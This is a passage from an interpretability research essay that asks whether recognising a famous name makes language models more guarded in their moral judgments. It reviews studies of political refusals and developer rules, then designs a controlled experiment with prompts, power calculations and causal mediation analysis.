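If a user asks "Is Wilson Brown evil?" without giving any context, the model may well reply that it has no record of him. This knowledge abstention can distort a comparison with LeBron James in a direction that is easy to overlook.

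A hypothetical model hedges in half of the replies in which it attempts a judgment, whoever the person is. It is asked 100 questions about unknown people and 100 about famous people, and it abstains on 80 of the questions about unknown people and none of those about famous people. It therefore hedges 10 times about the unknown people and 50 times about the famous ones. Recognition produces this gap of 40 percentage points by replacing replies like "I don't know who that is" with answers, half of which contain a hedge, without making the model any more inclined to hedge when it answers.

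A gate that only opens can therefore make hedged replies more common for famous people, despite the problem of sign. But it can't make the model more cautious once the model has started to judge. It also can't explain differences among people whom the model recognises equally well, and the forum user first noticed the restraint when comparing living leaders with dead historical figures, most of whom a model surely recognises.

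Now suppose the prompt says that Brown, a plumber, forged a signature on a planning application, and asks whether that was wrong. The model can answer without any stored facts about him. His unfamiliar name might still activate the "can't answer" features somewhat, and a reply could begin by noting that the model doesn't recognize his name, but a capable model should go on to condemn the forgery. If the model declined to judge Brown more often than James for the same act, that would be some evidence for a shared gate. The gate would be a poor explanation if the model were more guarded about James.

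If the user then asks whether Brown is evil, a careful model might be as guarded about Brown as about James, because it has too little information about Brown and much more than the forgery to consider about James.

### What researchers have detected behind political refusals

Political questions are the closest case where researchers have looked inside models. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, used 24 prompts on subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Xi Jinping, and 24 matched prompts on other subjects. Probes separated the two sets perfectly in all nine open models. This result means very little by itself, because with 48 prompts and thousands of dimensions, a probe could also perfectly separate randomly labelled prompts.

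In a harder test, Frank trained the probe on five of the six sensitive subjects and tried it on the sixth. At the best layer, it was right 94% to 100% of the time in the eight models tested. The models therefore seem to register political sensitivity in general. Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results, but for most of the models, average accuracy over the middle and later layers was nearly as high.

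The models used this information in very different ways. Human reviewers found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5 7B's replies to Chinese-language prompts and in none of those from GLM-4 9B, which mostly answered accurately. A related model, GLM-Z1, gave detailed answers to all 32 English prompts, some of them provocative, but refused about a fifth of the Chinese ones, though it surely recognised Tiananmen in both languages. Yi 1.5 9B also registered political sensitivity and almost never refused, but Frank left it out of the main results because of data quality problems.

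These results suggest that the repaired argument could fail, because a model might detect an attribute without having learned to respond to it. It could recognise a senator, retrieve the fact that she is a politician and still answer as bluntly as it would about a plumber.

Frank also compared the direction for political sensitivity with the one for harmful requests. In four of five models, their cosine similarity never exceeded 0.07. In GLM-4 it was 0.93 at an early layer, but only 0.16 with a broader set of political prompts. An earlier estimate of 0.83 for Yi, based on eight pairs of safety prompts, fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Caution about politics may therefore arise separately from the detection of harm. This makes premise 3 look slightly weaker, though directions at right angles can still affect the same decision.

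*How Alignment Routes* (2026), a follow-up, looked for the parts of the model that turn detected content into a refusal. In Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, an attention head in an intermediate layer starts the process, and later heads strengthen the signal to refuse. The intermediate head can't produce a refusal without the later computation. Gemma 2 2B also has the best-studied recognition latents, so it would be a good model for testing whether recognition influences these heads.

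Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found politically relevant features without deciding beforehand what to look for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, they trained a single set of features on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, with some features reserved for each model. Qwen's own features included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and narrower ones for Taiwan's sovereignty and the status of Hong Kong. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. The feature for agreement with the Party appeared in every training run, and the one for American exceptionalism appeared in four out of five.

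Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, looked for features in Qwen2.5 7B that a baseline of four other models did not account for. They found a cluster about emergency powers, media bans during unrest, and law-and-order arguments, and linked it to the model's political refusals. The cluster is distinctive only relative to those four models, and an automated rubric scored the replies.

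All of these features concern subjects, viewpoints or ways of framing an issue. None of the studies separated the effect of a person's name from the effect of the subject it brings up. The nearest case is Frank's report that Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only the harsher prompts, such as one calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator, while Chinese models also refused neutral questions. Phi-4's refusal looks a little like reluctance to condemn a living leader, but the harsh label or the sensitive subject could also explain it, and there was no matching prompt about an obscure official.

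### Rules that developers write

Developers may have trained this caution into models deliberately. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec, and announced a new version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. For a question about a living politician, the relevant norms could plausibly be those of a careful journalist.

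Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. But the description of the highest-ranking rules, which users can't override, now puts more emphasis on not exposing private information and not breaking the law. Defamation is unlawful in most countries, so a model could treat these rules as covering an unproven accusation against a real person.

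The previous version was more explicit about the danger. OpenAI (2025) said that one mistake a model could make was to give inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media might amplify, and it suggested expressing uncertainty as one remedy. It also aimed to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A false claim about a senator will probably spread further than one about a plumber, and Google's trouble over Blackburn shows how badly such a claim can hurt a company. Training on these principles could make a model hedge more about prominent people, even if no rule mentioned fame or office.

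A rule about political neutrality would have a different effect. Under the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, the model was to "assume an objective point of view", which TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* explains as representing significant viewpoints fairly and not taking an editorial stance. This rule would encourage hedging about controversial people, living or dead, but not about uncontroversial famous people. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also endorsed the freedom to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions, which counts against refusing to discuss a politician but not against listing several opinions of her.

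Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules of action and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude as more concerned with character and virtue. If that is right, Claude's caution about prominent people might come less from a particular rule than from a general disposition to be fair and careful, which would make it harder to predict from the constitution's text.

Even a clear rule is imperfect evidence of what a model does. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on some important rules, such as avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, the rule most likely to produce hedging.

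Trained rules and recognition can work together. A rule about real politicians can take effect only if the model identifies the name as a politician's, either from memory or from the prompt. Training would then explain why the caution exists, and recognition would help determine when it applies. The rules offer an alternative to the original argument's explanation only if they work without recognition, or if recognition merely supplies a fact that the prompt could have supplied.

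### The subject, the evidence and the writing style

A senator's name brings politics into the conversation, and the model may be reacting to that. In the study of political requests, Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models' refusals followed two distinctions familiar from research on censorship: whether the subject was domestic politics, and whether it could help people act collectively. Neither distinction depends on anyone's fame. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested for an effect of the subject by removing political content from prompts and checking how refusals changed. For moral judgments, one could compare how a model judges the same senator for forging a signature on a bill and for forging one on a gym membership.

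I think the most underrated explanation is that the evidence really is mixed. Suppose a model scores each piece of information it has about a person from −5 to +5. For the plumber, it has only the forged signature, at −4. For the senator, it has the same forgery (−4), an old scandal (−2), a popular law (+3) and years of charity work (+5), which average +0.5. A mixed answer about the senator's character is then accurate, and the model can give one without treating senators differently from anyone else.

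This explanation also fits the pattern in the forum record, where verdicts on harmful acts stayed about the same but labels for the whole person became more restrained. Even the contrast between dead and living figures could partly reflect the evidence, if the dead were notorious tyrants and the living were leaders whom people still argue about. The explanation is less convincing if a model is equally guarded about a famous person whose record is almost entirely bad.

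Finally, the model may have learned caution about living people from its training text, without any developer asking for it. Newspapers use words like "accused" and "alleged" when they write about the living, and Wikipedia has stricter sourcing rules for living people than for dead ones. One reason is that English and American law generally doesn't allow anyone to sue for defaming the dead.

If that is what happens, base models, which have had no chat training, should show it too. This comparison is imperfect because recent training text includes replies written by chatbots, which may already have learned to hedge. Examining internal features doesn't settle the question either. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for instance, make no claim about whether the political features they found came from deliberate training or from the data.

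### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below apply to prompts that all describe the same wrongdoing and ask the model to judge the person. Several explanations could be partly right at once, and no single comparison distinguishes all of them.

| Explanation | Famous athlete compared with unknown plumber | Real senator compared with invented senator, office stated for both | Living politician compared with a long-dead one, equally known and contested | Recognition signal raised for an invented name |
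|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared gate that recognition opens | Less guarded about the athlete | Less guarded about the real senator | No difference | Less guarded |
| Recognition retrieves attributes, and other features respond | More guarded about the athlete only if he is contested | Little difference, unless attributes other than office matter | More guarded about the living one, if being alive matters | Little change, as there is nothing to retrieve |
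| Trained rule against damaging errors about real people | More guarded about the athlete, if errors about him seem costlier | More guarded about the real senator | More guarded about the living one | More guarded, if the model now treats the person as real |
| Trained rule of political neutrality | No difference | Little difference | No difference | No change |
| Political subject alone | No difference | No difference | No difference, if the subject is equally sensitive | No change |
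| Real disagreement in the evidence | More guarded about the athlete, if his record is mixed | More guarded about the real senator, if her record is mixed | No difference | No change |
| Imitation of careful writing about the living | Little difference, as both are presumably alive | Little difference | More guarded about the living one, even in a base model | Little change |

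## How an experiment could test the link

To find out whether recognition makes a model more guarded, researchers would have to vary recognition and status independently. The simplest way is to ask about four kinds of people:

| | Holds office | Holds no office |
|---|---|---|
| **Model recognises the name** | Real senator | Famous athlete |
| **Model doesn't recognise the name** | Invented senator, whose office the prompt states | Invented private person |

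If caution depends on status, the model should be more guarded about senators, whether real or invented. If it depends on recognition, the model should be more guarded about real people, whether or not they are senators. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but most of its parts come from published studies.

### One set of prompts

A set could start with these four prompts:

1. In a made-up story, Cory Booker, who sits in the US Senate, arrived half an hour late for dinner with friends and didn't apologise. Was that inconsiderate?
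2. In a made-up story, LeBron James, who plays basketball, arrived half an hour late for dinner with friends and didn't apologise. Was that inconsiderate?
3. In a made-up story, Wilson Brown, who sits in the US Senate, arrived half an hour late for dinner with friends and didn't apologise. Was that inconsiderate?
4. In a made-up story, Wilson Brown, who plays basketball, arrived half an hour late for dinner with friends and didn't apologise. Was that inconsiderate?

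The conduct is mild and every prompt says the story is made up, so the experimenters don't accuse a real person of anything. Being late for dinner, unlike forging a planning document, also has nothing to do with holding office, so the person's office is no good reason for the model to judge the act differently.

The other prompts in the set vary three things:

| Change | New wording |
|---|---|
| Judge the person instead of the act | "Is he an inconsiderate person?" |
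| Praise instead of blame | "... drove half an hour to help friends move house. Was that considerate?" or "Is he a considerate person?" |
| Dead instead of living | "Hubert Humphrey, who sat in the US Senate and died decades ago," or "Wilt Chamberlain, who played basketball and died decades ago," with the same two descriptions for Wilson Brown |

The combinations make 32 prompts. Each would go into a new conversation with an anonymous user, because earlier answers and the user's apparent identity can affect a verdict.

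The job comes after the name so that prompts 3 and 4 are identical up to the last token of "Wilson Brown". The model's recognition signal at that token must therefore be the same in both prompts, and any difference between the replies must come from the job. The question about the person says "he" because repeating the name would give the model a second chance to recognise it.

Real people can't swap jobs in this way, so comparing Booker with James changes the person as well as the job. The experiment would therefore need many senators and athletes, and people in other offices and occupations.

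There is some evidence that models process judgments of mild conduct and real moral judgments similarly. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 open models and found ten attention heads in each that strongly influence moral verdicts. These heads accounted for the same share of the effect when the models judged manners, prudence, taste or reasoning (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.07). But the study measured verdicts rather than hedging, and a model might become guarded only when an accusation is serious. Researchers could test serious misconduct using only prompts 3 and 4, since Wilson Brown doesn't exist.

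People should check the scenarios before researchers test any model on them. Liga and colleagues had five annotators rate 242 pairs of phrases without knowing which category each pair was written for. They kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators agreed with the intended reading and the ratings were clear enough. In this experiment, annotators could judge whether holding office makes each act worse, and the researchers would keep only the acts that it doesn't make worse.

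### Four scores for each reply

The researchers would separately score abstention, hedging, the verdict on the act, and the label for the person. When the model abstains, they would also record its stated reason.

Combining refusals and hedges in one measure would hide differences between models. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Grok 4.3 refused 10% of political requests and offered opposing perspectives in 30% of replies, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3% but offered opposing perspectives in 42%.

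To measure abstention, researchers could reuse the judge model from *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, which sorts replies into six categories. On 574 replies that two people had also labelled, its balanced accuracy for knowledge abstention was 0.94. However, the judge is told to count a hedged reply as an answer if it contains any substance, so researchers would need a separate judge to measure hedging.

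The judges shouldn't know which condition a reply comes from. *Framing the Narrative* hid the condition from its three judge models and used their median score. In this experiment, a reply that mentions Senator Booker would reveal its condition, so a program should first replace names and jobs with neutral words. Human raters would then score a sample of the edited replies from every condition to check that the judges make similar errors in each. A judge that misses more hedges about athletes, for example, would create a false gap between conditions.

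Researchers often resubmit a prompt until the model gives a usable answer, as *Framing the Narrative* did up to five times. Here, that would discard the refusals and hedging under study, so the experiment has to analyse the first reply. Dropping refusals causes a similar problem. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* warns that the models left after such exclusions may be unusually willing to answer.

### How many prompts?

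Suppose a model hedges in 55% of replies about one group and 45% about another. The number of prompts needed per group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2475) / 0.1² ≈ 388,

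so about 390 prompts per condition. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes free software that does this calculation.

Matching prompts in pairs can reduce the number of prompts needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference within each pair, because some questions produce similar replies whatever else changes. If replies within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, about 194 pairs are enough.

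The required sample also grows if researchers write several versions of each scenario, because the replies to those versions aren't independent. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.2 among their replies, an unpaired design needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many replies, or nearly 1,100 per condition. Prompts about the same senator also form a group. In one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error.

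Testing whether office matters more for recognised names also requires many prompts, because it compares two gaps instead of two rates. Detecting a 10-point difference between the gaps takes about 780 unpaired prompts in each of the four cells.

Writing new versions of a prompt is better than running the same one repeatedly. When Amayuelas and colleagues measured the political slant of passages that were meant to be neutral, 88% of the variance was among differently worded prompts for the same model, language and topic. That share hardly changed when they removed the randomness from the models' output.

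A non-significant result wouldn't show that the gap is zero. The researchers should decide beforehand on the smallest gap that would matter and test whether the true gap is smaller than that, as Liga and colleagues did for their ratios. If the true gap is zero and the rates are near 50%, they would need about 430 unpaired prompts per condition to show that it is under 10 points, and about 1,700 to show that it is under 5.

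### Measuring recognition and status inside the model

If the replies differ, the researchers would next check that the internal recognition signal differs too. They would first ask the model for facts about each person, and keep only real people it describes correctly and invented names for which it gets nothing right. They would then measure the signal at the last token of each name. It should be much stronger for Booker than for Brown, and about equally strong for Booker and James.

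The choice of prompts determines what an intervention can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Copying activity between these prompts reveals components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that respond equally to any political leader. Similarly, copying activity from Booker to James can't reveal much about recognition, because the model recognises both. Copying it from Booker to the invented senator can reveal more, because the two prompts differ in whether the senator is known but state the same office.

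The researchers would compute a difference-in-means direction for recognition from other names. To give a prompt the value q along a direction d of length 1, they would change the residual stream x to

x + (q − x·d)d.

This leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. Che and Li also tried making such edits through a sparse autoencoder, but about three quarters of the resulting change, measured by length, was at right angles to the direction they wanted to edit.

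Researchers would need a separate direction for status, which they could compute at the end of the job description. They could use paired templates like those of Itai and colleagues, who tested each direction on 128 new pairs. The pairs would contrast governors, mayors and judges with bakers, drivers and singers. The names and jobs should all differ from those in the main experiment, so that the direction doesn't simply encode facts about Booker or the Senate.

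Even then, the direction might respond to political words rather than to status. Liga and colleagues found 91 latents in a small Llama model that seemed to respond to moral content, with an average activity of 0.150 on moral prompts. When they replaced the final word "morally" with "typically", the average fell to 0.007. A prompt about Wilson Brown "who cleans the US Senate" would help test this, because it includes the political words without giving him political office.

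### Causal mediation

Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) illustrate it in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* with a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. The aspirin also affects their illness, so the drug affects the illness both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin.

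Vig and colleagues applied this method to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. To see how much of this change passed through particular neurons, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set those neurons to their values from the "man" prompt. Unlike a doctor testing a drug on a patient, a researcher can run the same prompt both with and without the change.

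Here the name corresponds to the drug, the recognition signal to the aspirin, and hedging to the patient's health. In the notation of the installation and removal tests, with k for known names, u for unknown ones and Y now the hedging rate,

total effect = Y(k, z(k)) − Y(u, z(u))

indirect effect = Y(u, z(k)) − Y(u, z(u))

direct effect = Y(k, z(k)) − Y(u, z(k)).

The indirect and direct effects add up exactly to the total effect, as *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) also explains. Adding the known-name signal to prompts about unknown names measures the indirect effect. Removing the signal from prompts about known names gives a second estimate, Y(k, z(k)) − Y(k, z(u)), which can differ from the first.

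### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model hedges in 70% of 500 replies about real senators and 30% of 500 replies about invented senators. When researchers install the recognition signal from the real names, hedging about the invented senators rises to 34%. The signal then carries

(34 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.10

of the contrast. The other 36 points are the direct effect, which includes everything about the name that the signal doesn't capture.

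Suppose the 4-point rise comes from 35 replies that start to hedge and 15 that stop. McNemar's test, which uses only the replies that changed, gives a p-value of about 0.007, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. The 95% interval for the rise runs from about 1.3 to 6.7 points, or 0.03 to 0.17 of the contrast. The result would be good evidence that the signal has an effect, and equally good evidence that the signal at that token isn't the main reason for the gap.

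Suppose that removing the signal lowers hedging about real senators from 70% to 58%, which is 0.30 of the contrast. The signal then has three times as large an effect for real names as for invented ones. It might interact with something else that only a real name supplies, such as facts about the person. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that the direct and indirect effects, as Vig and colleagues define them, are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only in linear models. In this example the direct effect would be 28 points and the indirect effect 4, leaving 8 of the 40 points unexplained.

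The researchers would repeat both steps with the status direction, copying its value between prompts 3 and 4. If installing it made the model nearly as guarded about the basketball player as about the invented senator, status would explain the guardedness much better than recognition would.

### Restoring the signals after an earlier edit

The rescue test would show whether an earlier change acts through either signal. Its prompts should leave out Booker's office, so that the model has to retrieve it from his name. The researchers would weaken recognition in an early layer until hedging about real senators falls, then restore one signal in a later layer. To choose the early layer for Llama, Che and Li compared three layers on 100 pairs, then tested the best one on 400 other pairs.

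Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the early edit lowers hedging from 70% to 50%. Restoring the recognition signal raises it to 54%, while restoring the status signal instead raises it to 64%. The rescue fractions are 4/20 = 0.20 and 14/20 = 0.70. Recognition would then seem to affect hedging mainly through the signal that the person is a senator.

In a further test, the researchers could insert Booker's recognition signal into a prompt about Brown, once normally and once while holding the status signal at its original value. If hedging rises only in the normal run, recognition probably acts through status. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a more precise method, called path patching, in which an edit reaches only one chosen later component.

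### Controls

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. The first control is therefore a factual question, such as when Wilson Brown was born. Installing Booker's recognition signal should make the model abstain less often on this question. If it doesn't, the edit may be too weak or in the wrong place, and unchanged moral judgments would be only weak evidence that recognition doesn't affect them.

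Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model to start with because Liga and colleagues have identified attention heads that affect its moral verdicts. Che and Li also found that installing a recognition direction worked much better in this model than in Gemma 2 2B.

Hedging needs a positive control too. Researchers could compute a direction that separates prompts requesting a plain answer from prompts requesting several points of view. They could then run ordinary prompts with the activation along that direction set to its usual value for the several-views prompts. If that doesn't increase hedging, the method probably can't detect a smaller effect from recognition. They should also copy the entire residual stream at the last token of the name from one prompt to another, to see how much any signal at that token could contribute.

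The researchers would also move the residual stream the same distance in random directions, at the same layer and token. As another baseline, they would run the unedited model twice, because any difference between those runs comes from random variation in the replies or the scoring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines a test of this kind with paired comparisons and preset limits for what counts as no difference.

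A yes-or-no score for hedging can miss small changes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend adding a continuous measure, such as the difference between two logits. This experiment could compare the logits for openings like "Yes" and "It depends". But an edit that simply damages the model can also reduce this difference, so the researchers would also need to read the full replies. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of measure can change which components appear important.

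### What each outcome would mean

The researchers should write down their interpretations before seeing the results. The table assumes that the positive controls work unless it says otherwise.

| Outcome | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Hedging differs by less than the limit set beforehand in all four cells | The model shows no meaningful caution based on status or recognition for this conduct, so there is no effect to trace. |
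| Hedging is higher for both kinds of senator, and recognition makes no difference | Status matters, and the model doesn't need to recognise the name. |
| Hedging is higher for real people, but installing and removing the recognition signal have almost no effect | Something else about real names matters, perhaps retrieved facts, or the signal has backups. |
| Installing the recognition signal increases hedging, and random directions don't | Recognition can help to produce caution at ordinary strength. |
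| Installing the recognition signal reduces hedging | Recognition makes the model more willing to judge, which contradicts the proposed link. |
| Removal reduces hedging, but installation has little effect | The model relies on recognition together with another signal. |
| Installation increases hedging, but removal has little effect | Recognition is enough to cause caution, but other signals can replace it. |
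| Recognition has an effect only when the status signal is free to change | Recognition mainly lets the model retrieve the person's status. |
| The model is equally guarded about praise and blame | It avoids judging prominent people in general, rather than accusing them. |
| The gap appears only for living people | Being alive matters, so an explanation based on recognition or office alone is incomplete. |
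| Random directions have the same effect as the recognition signal | The edit probably disrupts the model, whatever the direction means. |
| The edit doesn't change factual abstention, or the hedging control fails | The experiment can't settle whether recognition affects moral caution. |
| The intervals include both zero and a large effect | The experiment needs more prompts. |

A result could fit several rows. For example, a model might hedge more about living senators mostly because of their status and slightly because of recognition.

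### Confounds

The names of famous people appear more often in training data than invented ones, so a difference in refusals or hedging could reflect how common a name is. It would help to compare two names for the same person, as Che and Li did with abbreviated names. For example, a model may recognise "Bill Clinton" but not his birth name, "William Jefferson Blythe III". If it is more guarded about "Bill Clinton", that can't be due to a difference between two people, though the more common name may still help it recall more facts.

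Those retrieved facts are the hardest confound to remove. Researchers could include short biographies of Booker and Brown in the prompt, giving them equally mixed records. This would reduce the difference in available facts, although the model could still add facts about Booker from its training. Copying the entire residual stream would transfer those facts along with recognition, so only the narrower edit tests recognition itself.

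Redundancy could also hide a real effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes the total effect of an edit, which includes the responses of later components, from its direct effect on the output. A large direct effect with a small total effect would suggest that later components compensated for the edit. The researchers could then edit several tokens and layers together, though this would be more likely to produce unnatural states.

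These problems are reasons to state the experiment's assumptions openly. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked at 30 papers on the inner workings of models, mainly their abstracts, and found no sign of a section on the assumptions behind their causal claims. For this experiment, the main assumptions are that:

- the edited signals cover the important routes from the name to the reply;
- the edits don't activate routes that the model normally leaves unused;
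- the hedging score measures moral caution rather than a general writing style.

The researchers should test at least one of these and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false. They could check the last one by measuring whether the model also hedges more when asked harmless questions about the same people, such as whether they would enjoy a film.

Researchers outside AI companies can make these edits only in models whose weights are public. Small open models may hedge for different reasons from the systems most people use, or hardly hedge at all. Liga and colleagues studied 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and gave even the chat versions plain text without the usual conversation format. An experiment on hedging would have to use the conversation format, because conversation training may cause the hedging.

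The behavioural part of the experiment needs no access to weights, so researchers could also run it on current commercial models. If a commercial model showed the same pattern as the open model across all 32 prompts, the open model's internal results would be more relevant to it, but the two models could still produce the pattern in different ways. Only the commercial model's developer could test this directly. Anthropic, for example, could use the recognition features it found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
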